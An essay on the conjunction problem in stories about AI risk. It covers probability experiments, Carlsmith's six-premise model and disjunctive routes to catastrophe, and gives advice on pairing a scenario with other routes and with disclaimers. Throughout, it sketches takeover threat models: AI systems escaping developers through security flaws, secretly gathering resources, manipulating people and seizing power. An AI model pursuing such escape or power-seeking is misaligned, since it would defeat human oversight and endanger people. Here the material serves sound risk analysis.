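# Using several scenarios to offset the conjunction problem in stories about AI risk

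## Why added detail makes a risk story more convincing and less likely

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often do so with a story. A writer may describe a sequence of events, with companies, dates and decisions, that ends with humans losing control of advanced AI systems, rather than simply say that this may happen. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a well-known example. A scenario is a description of this kind, whether or not its writer claims anything about its probability. The outcome is the general event the writer is warning about, here the loss of control, and it could usually happen in ways the story leaves out.

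Readers can picture a scenario more easily than a general warning, and they often find it more believable. But the details that make a story concrete or convincing nearly always make it less likely to happen exactly as told, and they can never make it more likely. This is called the conjunction problem. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, and writers on global catastrophe adopted the idea from them about thirty years later.

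### The arithmetic of a long story

Under the conjunction rule, a theorem of probability, the probability that A and B both happen is never higher than the probability of A alone (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)), because every possible future that contains both A and B also contains A. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, note that the rule holds whether or not A and B are independent, and for any probabilities a person assigns. Two people who disagree about the probability of every event in a scenario must therefore still agree that the whole scenario is no more likely than its least likely part.

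The probability of a ten-step story is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step is 80% likely given the ones before it. Most readers would readily accept any one of those steps, but the whole story has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%. The table gives the same calculation for other invented values.

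| Probability of each step, given the ones before | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Each step's probability should be estimated given the steps before it. In a well-made story the early steps make the later ones more likely, so a critic who multiplies together the probability of each event on its own will usually get too low a figure. Some details also lower the story's probability more than others. A detail that follows almost certainly from the rest of the story barely lowers it, whereas naming the month in which something happens may reduce it by nine tenths.

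The 11% is the probability that every step of the story happens. If the tenth step is the outcome itself, the outcome is at least 11% likely, and more likely than that if any other sequence of events could also lead to it.

### What happened when forecasters read a longer forecast

The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman described a fictitious woman called Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student concerned about social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the combination.

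Their experiments on forecasts are closer to a risk story. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the probability of various events in the following year, on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Half the students judged a massive flood somewhere in North America in which more than 1,000 people drown. The other half judged an earthquake in California that causes a flood in which more than 1,000 people drown. The second event is a special case of the first, with a place and a cause added, yet its average estimate was higher, at 3.1% compared with 2.2%. (These are geometric means, which suit estimates spread over several orders of magnitude.)

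Three months later Tversky and Kahneman put questions of the same form to 115 participants in the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some point in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension in the same year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

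So the professionals rated the longer forecast more than three times as likely as the shorter one, even though the shorter one comes true whenever the longer one does. An argument the two psychologists make about another of their experiments implies that even this ratio understates the error. Lowering the higher estimate to 0.14%, to match the other, would be enough only if every break in relations involved an invasion of Poland. If half of them did (an invented share), the estimate for the longer forecast would be nearly seven times too high relative to the other.

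A third item produced a weaker effect. The forecasters gave a 30% drop in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, and gave such a drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a large fall in consumption already brings a price rise to mind, so mentioning one adds little. This is a guess, but it matters to the dispute over what the experiment proves.

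Tversky and Kahneman attribute the Linda result to representativeness. When asked how probable something is, people instead judge how well it matches a mental model, such as a stereotype of a person or a picture of how a country behaves. Resemblance does not follow the conjunction rule, because an added detail can increase it. A feminist bank teller resembles Linda more than a bank teller does, just as adding eyebrows to a drawn face can make it look more like another face that has them. When separate groups of students ranked the statements about Linda by resemblance and by probability, their average rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98). When the experimenters removed the character sketch and described her only as a 31-year-old woman, nearly everyone followed the rule.

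A causal link has a similar effect in forecasts. An invasion of Poland would explain a diplomatic break, and people find it more natural to ask how likely the break would be after an invasion than how likely both events are together. Tversky and Kahneman propose that the high answer to the first question raises people's estimate for the second. They tested the effect of a causal link by asking students about a survey of men's health. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more probable that a man in the survey had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the question was about one man having had a heart attack and another, unrelated man being over 55, so that neither fact could explain the other, the figure fell to 29%.

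These results bear on stories about AI because scenario writers supply causes and motives as part of their craft. But the evidence is indirect. Each forecast in the experiments was one sentence long and added one event, and Tversky and Kahneman say they designed their problems to provoke errors, so the percentages cannot show how common such errors are in ordinary life. The experiments also did not measure how much a forty-page narrative inflates a reader's estimate.

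Some changes of wording also make the error less common. In a version of the heart attack question that asked for percentages, 65% of students gave the combination the higher figure. That share fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when they gave a count out of 100 men instead of a percentage, and to 11% with both changes. But explicit argument helped little with the Linda question, where 65% of students preferred a bad argument from resemblance to a correct argument from inclusion.

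### From the laboratory to writing on catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applied these findings to catastrophic risk in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), a chapter drafted for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argues that vivid, specific scenarios distort spending as well as estimates. People might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a Chinese attack with nanotechnology than for a defence against such an attack from any source, although the defence would protect them against more threats. He cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the American government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

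The chapter also describes a 1993 experiment in which Johnson and colleagues asked business students about to travel to Bangkok what they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, the students offered more for narrower cover. They would pay $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for the flights both ways, and $7.44 for the entire trip.

Detail can also make a reassuring story misleading. Yudkowsky describes the reassurance "this will not destroy us, because of A, B, C, D and E", where the failure of any one of the five could be fatal. If each condition has a 90% chance of holding given the earlier ones, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that all five hold is about 59%. The probabilities in an optimistic account of AI development, in which each laboratory and regulator does its part in turn, should be multiplied in the same way as those in a pessimistic one.

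In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky (2007) offers readers of forecasts advice on avoiding this error. The Istanbul forecasters could not have caught it by comparing the two versions, since each of them saw only one. He argues that they could have avoided it by being alarmed at the word "and" and by thinking about all the other reasons the two powers might break off relations. He recommends measuring improbability in bits, where each bit halves the probability, so that people add up the improbabilities of details instead of averaging them. In his example, a one-bit claim and a four-bit claim have a combined improbability of five bits, or one chance in 32. (This assumes that the claims are independent; otherwise the second claim's improbability has to be measured given the first.) On the same scale, each 80% step in the ten-step story adds about a third of a bit. One such step is easy to overlook,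 but ten of them cut the probability to about a ninth.

The essay also advises asking how anyone knows each part of a story. Someone who describes a future war in which China refuses to sign a treaty, for example, should have a reason for naming China. Evidence that a treaty would be hard to enforce supports only that part of the story, but a reader who takes the story as a whole will tend to believe all of it. This seems to be the essay's most useful advice for judging AI scenarios, because it doesn't require numbers.

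### When a detail is news to the reader

In a comment on *Burdensome Details*, Nick Tarleton objected to the Istanbul result. He imagined a case in which an invasion of Poland was the only likely cause of a diplomatic break, no forecaster would have thought of it unprompted, and it seemed fairly likely once mentioned. Forecasters given the longer version would then know something the others did not, and could reasonably give a higher probability. The other group's lower figure would reflect a failure of imagination, which is a different error from the conjunction fallacy. Tarleton admitted that his version of the Polish example was implausible, but he expected that real cases like it exist.

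A later commenter, Hastings, offered a purer case. Suppose someone claims that a number well over a hundred digits long has a factor beginning with the digit 2. Hardly anyone can check this, so a sensible estimate of its probability falls short of certainty. A second claim then names such a factor. Anyone with a computer can confirm it by division in seconds, which also confirms the first claim. A person can therefore reasonably give both claims together a higher probability than they earlier gave the first alone.

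Richard Kennaway's answer under the same essay shows the limits of the objection. The result of the division is new information, and a person who has it must become certain of the first claim too. The conjunction rule applies to judgments that one person makes at one time on the same information. It allows an estimate to rise between a short question and a longer one that teaches the reader something, but anyone who has learned of the possible invasion cannot consistently judge an invasion and a break together to be more likely than a break.

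If the objection is right that the mention of Poland told the second group of forecasters something true and relevant, the first group's 0.14% was too low. The second group's 0.47% was too high if the mention only made the scenario more vivid. As a reply under Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy* (2007) notes, comparing the two estimates cannot show which is wrong. Tversky and Kahneman allow for this by reserving the word "fallacy" for people who compare the two statements directly and calling a discrepancy between separate groups a "conjunction error". They also report that adding a motive raises the judged probability of a crime when the motive is plausible and does not come to mind by itself, which is also when it would be informative.

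The objection cannot explain why people make the error even when they see both statements. The students who judged the heart attack question saw both versions at once, and it is common knowledge that older men have more heart attacks. In another experiment, 125 students bet on the rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, for a real prize of $25. Asked to pick a sequence that would turn up somewhere in 20 rolls, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over the same sequence without its first green, although the longer one can never appear without the shorter. Here the added detail could not have revealed an overlooked cause. So the fallacy is real, and the Istanbul figures probably reflect both the fallacy and some legitimate learning, though nobody can tell from the data how much of each.

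Readers who learn from a story about AI of a route to disaster they had never considered may reasonably think disaster more likely afterward, a rise related to what psychologists call the unpacking effect. They can test their judgment by checking that disaster still seems at least as likely as the story itself. Anyone who thinks a disaster involving the story's particular company and year is more likely than disaster in general has made a mistake.

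### Credulous readers, sceptical readers, and the case for detail

Readers can misjudge such a story in two opposite ways. Credulous readers find it so coherent that they take it for a probable forecast. Sceptical readers see, correctly, that events will almost certainly not follow the plot, but then dismiss the general warning too. Suppose the ten-step story has its 11% chance of coming true, and the outcome has a 30% chance by all routes together (again an invented figure). Credulous readers give the story 30% or more, while sceptical readers give the outcome 11% or less. Both treat the story and the outcome as one claim with one probability.

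The experiments described above document the first failure, at least for short forecasts, but the support for the second is mostly argument and observation. A commenter named Richard, replying to Yudkowsky, wrote that writers generally offer a detailed future to mean that something like it will happen, and warned of a "very real danger" that some people will take the invented details for the substance of the claim. A reader who makes that mistake needs to find only one unlikely detail to feel that he has refuted the whole claim. The two failures are also hard to address together, because stressing how improbable the story is will make the credulous reader more cautious but may give the sceptical one a reason to stop reading.

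Writers have good reasons to keep the details, even though dropping them would be the simplest solution. One reason, according to Richard, is that many people have trouble with purely abstract claims. When they hear a general warning about reckless experiments, they either connect it to nothing or imagine something quite different from what the speaker meant. *Frankenstein* gets the warning across, even though it has practically no chance of coming true as written. Tversky and Kahneman themselves accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object mainly to using scenarios as the primary way to estimate probabilities.

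They also defend detail more generally. A speaker who is unsure of the truth has to balance saying more against being right. A forecast that inflation will end the year between 6% and 9% may be more useful to a listener than a forecast of between 3% and 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be correct. On this account, the value of a message is the information it would carry if true, weighted by the probability that it is true, so added detail can raise the value while lowering the probability. A warning that AI might somehow go badly is very likely to be true but is too vague for a legislator or an engineer to act on. Detail also makes a story easier to criticise, because readers can only ask Yudkowsky's question of how anyone knows a particular step if the writer has committed to one.

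Writers who want to keep the detail and avoid both failures can use any of four techniques. They can pair the story with a disjunctive argument, which holds that the outcome is likely because any one of several routes would be enough to produce it. They can add a disclaimer, such as "one of many possible futures", that tells readers how to take the story. They can write a branching story, in which a shared opening leads to two or more endings. Or they can publish a scenario set, a group of separate scenarios for readers to compare.

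## Pairing the story with an argument that there are many routes to the same outcome

In the invented example above, a ten-step story had an 11% chance of coming true, while its outcome had a 30% chance. The other 19 percentage points come from futures that reach the outcome by another route. If a writer publishes only the story, readers have to guess how likely those other futures are, and a reader who has seen only one route to disaster may well guess near zero.

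In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, a summary of his 2018 chapter, Kaj Sotala objects to relying on a single scenario. He writes that most discussion has assumed a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. People who focus on that scenario may miss the alternatives, and critics can rightly complain that it depends on many very specific details. He proposes describing several paths instead, any one of which would be bad enough.

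A route is broader than a story. "An AI system escapes from its developers and seizes power" is a route, and it covers many stories with different companies, years and methods of escape. A story cannot be more likely than its route, and a route cannot be more likely than the outcome. So the writer first has to separate the probability of the story from the probability of the outcome, which is the combined probability of all the routes.

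### Combining the routes

The outcome happens if at least one route does. Its probability depends on the probability of each route (p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) and on how much the routes overlap. The last column of the table assumes five routes, each with an invented probability of 5%.

| How the routes are related | Probability of the outcome | Five routes at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No two can happen in the same future | p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ | 25% |
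| They are independent | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) | 22.6% |
| They overlap completely | The largest of the p's | 5% |

If the five routes are independent, each has a 95% chance of not happening, so the chance that none of them happens is 0.95^5, or 77.4%. The chance that at least one happens is therefore 22.6%. If the routes overlap completely, the less likely ones happen only in futures where the likeliest one does, so five equally likely routes would all happen together or not at all. However the five routes are related, the probability of at least one is at least 5% and at most 25%.

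Writers who add up the probabilities of their routes assume that no two routes could happen in the same future. This makes little difference when the probabilities are small and independent, but five routes at 30% each would add up to an impossible 150%. If those routes were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 83%.

The larger danger is that routes to an AI catastrophe tend to share conditions. Suppose, using invented figures, that all five routes require AI systems that can out-plan human institutions, that such systems have a 50% chance of being built, and that each route then has an independent 10% chance. Each route still has a probability of 5%, but the probability of the outcome is now 20.5%. If the shared condition has only a 10% chance and each route has a 50% chance once it holds, the probability of the outcome falls to 9.7%, although each route is still at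 5%. Adding more routes cannot make the outcome more likely than a condition that all of them need.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post that works backward from a bad outcome, points out that a measure against one scenario may make another more likely. For example, restricting the most advanced models to governments and trusted parties could reduce some dangers, but the risk of concentrated power might be a reason for the opposite policy. If closing one route tends to open another, the two will seldom happen together, and the probability that at least one happens will be closer to the sum of their separate probabilities. A writer who recommends a policy because of one story should therefore check how it would affect the other routes.

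### A conjunctive model: Carlsmith's six premises

The EA Forum wiki entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes two ways to model a catastrophe. In a conjunctive model, several conditions must all hold, so the catastrophe is at most as likely as the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the catastrophe is at least as likely as the most likely condition.

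Joseph Carlsmith built a conjunctive model in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) while working at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The model estimates how likely it is that AI systems which seek power against their developers' wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

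| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems without unintended power-seeking than to build ones that have it but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
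| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These premises are much broader than the steps of a story, since they name no company or method of attack, and no year except the deadline. Many different stories could satisfy all six. Even so, Carlsmith says the picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong.

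He treats the 5% as a lower bound, because such a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises are false. For example, someone might build these systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. He also leaves out catastrophes that do not centre on power-seeking AI, such as those in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

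In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Modest increases in the probabilities of several premises could produce a change of that size. For example, if the probabilities of the first five rose to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% (invented revisions), the product would be about 10%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The list of premises probably deserves more attention than the product.

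### Disjunctive models: Soares and Sotala

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) puts the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI) at over 90% within his contemporaries' lifetimes, because he thinks survival is a narrow target. He wrote *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) in response to people who thought he saw catastrophe as the narrow target, one that humanity would somehow hit.

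His requirements for survival fall into three groups. Conditions in the world must give a leading organisation a workable plan and enough time to carry it out. Researchers must solve the technical problem of making AI systems safe and see every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it. The organisation that builds the first such systems must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and keep its technology from leaking. A failure in any group could be enough for ruin, which is why he calls ruin disjunctive.

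Soares anticipates the objection that these requirements are correlated, so nobody should multiply their separate probabilities, and he agrees with it. A civilisation competent enough to meet one requirement is more likely to meet the others, so its chance of survival is higher than the product of those probabilities. To use invented numbers, if each of three requirements had a 40% chance of being met, the chance of survival would be 6.4% if they were independent and 40% if meeting one meant meeting them all. Soares remains pessimistic because he thinks the common factor is humanity's general competence, which he rates very low, citing the American government's response to COVID-19. He also concedes that some requirements trade off against each other, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination.

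In a comment, a reader called titotal objected that Soares had left out a crucial premise, that an early AI system which turned against humanity would win. Every failure on Soares's list leads to ruin only if that is true. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is so limited that AI could easily surpass it at science and engineering.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) also gives a disjunctive argument that AI could quickly outperform humans. On this argument, an AI system that could do science and engineering might have any of several advantages, including speed and mathematical ability, and each would be sufficient by itself. This is a good reply to the conjunction problem if each advantage really is sufficient, but the argument isn't disjunctive if each merely helps and a system would need several together. Even if AI does outperform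 people at research, the claim that it would defeat them needs separate support.

Sotala's version is more useful to a storyteller because it lists alternatives to parts of the standard plot. An AI system might gain dangerous capabilities by rapidly improving itself, or it might be good at just one thing, such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people. It might escape from its developers, or they might release it for profit, out of conviction, or because they trust it. It might even stay confined while running a company in practice, because its advice has always been right and no manager dares to ignore it. There may be one such system or many.

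He combines these parts into four short scenarios. In one, an AI escapes, secretly gathers influence and resources, and then attacks humanity. In another, governments and companies hand over their decisions to AI systems one at a time because the systems are profitable and good at the work.

Sotala calls his paths disjunctive, but most of his scenarios require an AI that has dangerous capabilities and is also free, at least in practice, to use them. The paths are disjunctive in that each of these two conditions can be met in many ways. Suppose a story meets each condition in one particular way, with an invented probability of 10%, so that the story's chance is 1%. If there are four independent ways to meet each condition, all at 10%, then each condition has a 34% chance of being met, and both together have about a 12% chance. The outcome is then nearly twelve times as likely as the story,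 though it still requires both conditions.

### Combining both kinds of model

Real risks usually combine conjunctive and disjunctive parts. The EA Forum entry gives the simplest case, in which a disaster follows from two conditions together or from a third alone. With C1, C2 and C3 for the conditions, the formula is:

P(outcome) = P(C1 and C2) + P(C3) − P(C1 and C2 and C3)

The subtraction is there because the first two terms count the futures in which all three conditions hold twice.

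*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a distinction that fits this form. It contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as an open takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms from AI slowly weaken economic and political structures until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Let C1 be that developers deploy a powerful system that seeks control, C2 that nobody stops it, and C3 that accumulated damage ends in collapse.

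Suppose C1 has a 40% chance, C2 a 25% chance given C1, and C3 an independent 5% chance (all invented). The takeover route then has a 10% chance, and the outcome has a chance of 10% + 5% − 0.5%, or 14.5%. If a critic proves that people would always stop a rogue system, the chance of the takeover route falls to zero, but the outcome still has a 5% chance. Readers can't learn this from the takeover story alone, because it leaves out C3.

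### When multiplying stages is a mistake

Carlsmith's procedure is open to the objection that it commits what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In this fallacy, someone lists many stages that an event has to pass through, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies the probabilities, and gets a tiny number. Yudkowsky says this method can make almost any event look improbable, including events that go on to happen.

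His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver in August 2015. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article on the subject, recounts that Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president, from an early free-for-all to a possible fight at the party convention. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying the six chances gives 1.6%, which Silver rounded up to 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

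Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so Trump's victory alone doesn't prove that Silver made a mistake. Better evidence of one comes from late March 2016, when Trump had passed four stages and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures left two 50% stages at that point, which implied a 25% chance. His probabilities for the later stages seem to describe Trump as he was in August 2015. Silver's team had compared him to earlier failed candidates such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, as Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune*, but once Trump had won primaries he was no longer much like them.

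The wiki article describes three errors in such calculations. Forecasters fail to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages, or know that they should but underestimate how much those stages would surprise them. They treat a stage as necessary when the outcome can happen without it. In Trump's case, the sixth stage never took place because he had already won enough delegates. They also avoid very high probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the result, and a motivated sceptic can always think of another stage. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* likewise criticised Silver for choosing six stages arbitrarily, giving each of them 50% and treating them as independent.

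Suppose Silver had kept the six stages but raised the probability after each success, starting at 50% and moving to 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%. The product of these invented figures is about 13%. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes a May 2016 post-mortem in which Silver wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. Multiplying six stages could therefore have given him an answer in that range, and his error was in the probabilities he chose.

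Yudkowsky goes further and recommends never using the method. Jeff Kaufman disagrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, partly in self-defence, because Yudkowsky had called his estimate of whether cryonics would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. (Cryonics is freezing dead people in the hope that later technology can revive them.) Kaufman replies that he did use conditional probabilities, saw only one serious path from freezing to revival, and had wanted the answer to be favourable. He adds that businesses routinely estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps by multiplying the rates for each step, and that this works a lot better than guessing the final figure directly.

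Kaufman is right that the method can be sound, since the multiplication is a theorem of probability. It gives the right answer if every stage is necessary, every probability takes the earlier stages as given, and the forecaster is willing to write 95% or 99% where the evidence supports it. But the business example is weaker support for using the method on AI, because a company can measure how many visitors who reach one step go on to the next, whereas nobody has a record of civilisations that built power-seeking AI. Kaufman also says it is really hard to imagine having seen the earlier steps come true, and gives this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

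Carlsmith knew of the objection and tested his figures by regrouping the argument into three premises. He gave these 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He finds this only mildly reassuring because he was already used to thinking in six premises. He also warns that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to be true. A writer can check a story the same way by estimating its probability in three large steps and then in ten small ones. If the two results differ greatly, at least one set of numbers is wrong.

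### Many ways for things to go well

People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe can also use a disjunctive argument. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, any one of them going right would prevent it. Carlsmith restates his case in this form in an appendix. In the three-premise version, the systems may not be feasible by 2070 (35%). If they are feasible, making them safe may not be much harder than making dangerous ones that look attractive (65%). If it is much harder, the systems may still not disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (80%). The chance that at least one of these holds is about 95%. The estimate is the same as before, but readers may feel quite differently about it when it is presented as three ways to be safe rather than three steps to disaster.

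Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, develop this approach. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

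They picture these as layers of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so the probability of destruction is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each layer has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. If each layer's chance of working is 10%, the probability rises to about 66%, and if it is 90%, the probability falls to 0.01%.

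Cappelen and colleagues argue that each survival story faces its own serious difficulty. A ban, for instance, would need competitors to agree, though they all want the benefits of advanced AI. Cappelen and colleagues think anyone who dismisses the risk must be unreasonably confident in at least some of the stories. They also want to shift the burden of proof to sceptics, who would have to explain how humanity survives instead of only finding fault with stories of destruction.

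But the multiple-stage fallacy can arise here too. An optimist who lists eight survival stories instead of four, at 50% each, brings the probability of destruction down to 0.4%. Soares's method has the opposite weakness, because a pessimist can keep adding requirements for survival. Soares disagrees with Cappelen and colleagues largely over whether the items in a list are alternatives or requirements. They hold that AI systems with harmless goals would be enough for survival, while he treats the research needed to produce such systems as one requirement among several, since somebody also has to have the time to do it and the judgment to use the result. A single survival story can therefore depend on a long conjunction of requirements that the list doesn't show.

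Leonard Dung's published reply, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, raises a different problem, which is that the calculation is right only if the four stories cover every way of surviving. Dung describes a future with many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile to human goals and beyond human control, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. The original paper counts such cases as oversight, which Dung considers a poor fit. A forecaster who leaves them out when estimating the chance of oversight will overestimate the chance of destruction.

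Adding a fifth story called "everything else" makes the list logically complete, but Dung argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. He proposes estimating the risk twice, once from a list of ways to be destroyed and once from a list of ways to survive. Forecasters will miss some items on both lists, which makes the first estimate of the risk too low and the second too high. The two estimates therefore give a lower and an upper bound, and if the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong.

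This check is sensible, but the bounds are less secure than they sound. Omitting a story shifts the result in a known direction, but a bad estimate for a story on the list can shift it either way. Someone who is too hopeful about a research ban could easily get an "upper bound" that is below the true risk. The two bounds must also concern the same event. Carlsmith's 5% and Cappelen and colleagues' estimate can't be the ends of one range, because the first covers one kind of catastrophe before 2070, while the second covers a few thousand years and counts a severe loss of human autonomy as failure to survive.

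In her reply, *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh questions the assumption that one working layer is enough. She draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction and compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis, in which no single bank sets out to wreck the economy but the system gradually becomes fragile. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, yet widespread use of weaker systems could still leave institutions vulnerable to collapse. If she is right, some of the layers would not ensure survival on their own, and the Swiss cheese calculation underestimates the risk.

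### Writing the pair

The writer should first state the outcome precisely enough for a reader to tell which futures count, preferably with a date. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many badly designed AI systems rebel early, cause catastrophic damage and are then contained. This is a route to ten million deaths, his threshold for a global catastrophe, but not to a permanent loss of human control. A writer who warns of loss of control in one paragraph and mass death in the next will count routes to two different outcomes.

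The story should then follow a single route, with as much detail as it needs. The other routes need only a sentence or two each, but they should differ in how they work. An AI's escape from a Californian laboratory and an escape from a Chinese one follow the same route, so listing both gives a false impression of variety. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is a useful source of candidates because it summarises each argument separately, alongside selected counterarguments. A longer list isn't always better, since the number of routes can itself inflate readers' estimates of the risk.

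Finally, the writer should mark which steps in the story something else could replace and which ones every route needs. The table does this for an invented story in which a system escapes from a company called Norvane in 2031 and seizes power. The outcome is that humans permanently lose control to AI systems by 2050.

| Step in the story | What could replace it | Does every route need it? |
|---|---|---|
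| Norvane builds the system in 2031 | Another developer, or another year before 2050 | No |
| The system has goals its developers did not intend | Systems that do as they are told, but to which people hand over too much | No |
| It escapes through a security flaw | Its developers release it for profit, or managers simply obey its advice | No |
| It gains power through cyberattacks | Manipulation, biological weapons or a gradual transfer of decisions | No |
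| AI systems become able to run or overpower major institutions | Nothing | Yes |
| People fail to take control back | Nothing | Yes |

The "yes" rows deserve the most evidence, because they limit the probability of the whole outcome. If the writer thinks there is a 40% chance that AI systems will gain such abilities by 2050, the outcome can't be more than 40% likely, however many routes the table allows. A sceptical reader can also use these rows to see which objections would count against the warning. Showing that people could always take control back would refute the warning as well as the story, while showing that Norvane's security is excellent would undermine little more than the story.

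The finished text can put all this in one paragraph beside the story:

> This story is about humans permanently losing control to AI systems by 2050. It follows one route, in which a system escapes and seizes power. Humans could also lose control if companies released such systems deliberately, or if governments came to depend on them so heavily that nobody could take back decision-making. The company, the year and the break-in could all be different. But every route requires that AI systems can run or overpower major institutions, and that people fail to regain control. A reader who doubts either condition has a reason to doubt the warning, not just this story.

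## Telling readers that the story is only one possibility

The paragraph about Norvane takes a hundred words to explain how the story relates to the warning. Most writers use a sentence or two to say that the story is one of many possible futures, or that it isn't a prediction, and then start telling it. A disclaimer like this takes almost no effort to write, but its value depends on what the writer claims in it and whether readers take notice of it.

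### What a disclaimer commits its writer to

Writers use short disclaimers that sound alike to make quite different claims, and each kind leaves unanswered some questions that a critic may fairly ask. The wordings in the table are invented.

| Disclaimer | What the writer still claims | What a critic may ask |
|---|---|---|
| "This is one of many ways it could happen" | The story is possible, and other stories reach the same outcome | What are the others, and which steps do they share with this one? |
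| "This is a scenario, not a prediction" | The story is possible and worth thinking about | Why this story? How likely is the outcome? |
| "This is fiction" | Nothing about the events | Could the things the plot relies on really happen? |
| "This is what we recommend" | The future in the story would be good, and people could bring it about | Could they? Would it work? |
| "This is our best guess, and we give it a 2% chance" | The number, and that no equally detailed story is more likely | Where does the number come from? |

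A recommendation such as *AI 2040* can be good even if it is unlikely to happen, because people often ignore good advice, but it fails if nobody could carry it out. A writer who calls a story fiction doesn't have to defend its events, but one who then uses it to argue for a policy has to defend whatever parts of the plot the argument relies on. If the plot depends on an AI system copying itself out of a data centre, a critic may ask whether a system could do that.

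"Not a prediction" is the vaguest of these phrases. A writer may mean that the story probably won't happen, that nobody should rely on its details, or that he has no view on its probability. The phrase also applies only to the story, so a writer who uses it but says elsewhere that AI will probably kill everyone has still made a prediction.

A different weakness of the phrase "one of many possible futures" is that it is true whether the other futures all end well or all end in disaster. The invented ten-step story had an 11% chance of coming true, which leaves 89% for those other futures. The phrase may help credulous readers, but it gives sceptical ones no reason to take the story's outcome seriously.

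### The disclaimers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Part II of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a story about Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic, and it ends in human extinction. The printed story comes with caveats that it is only an example, but the fullest disclaimers are in an online supplement. At the top of the supplement's *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that "there are many other ways the future could go".

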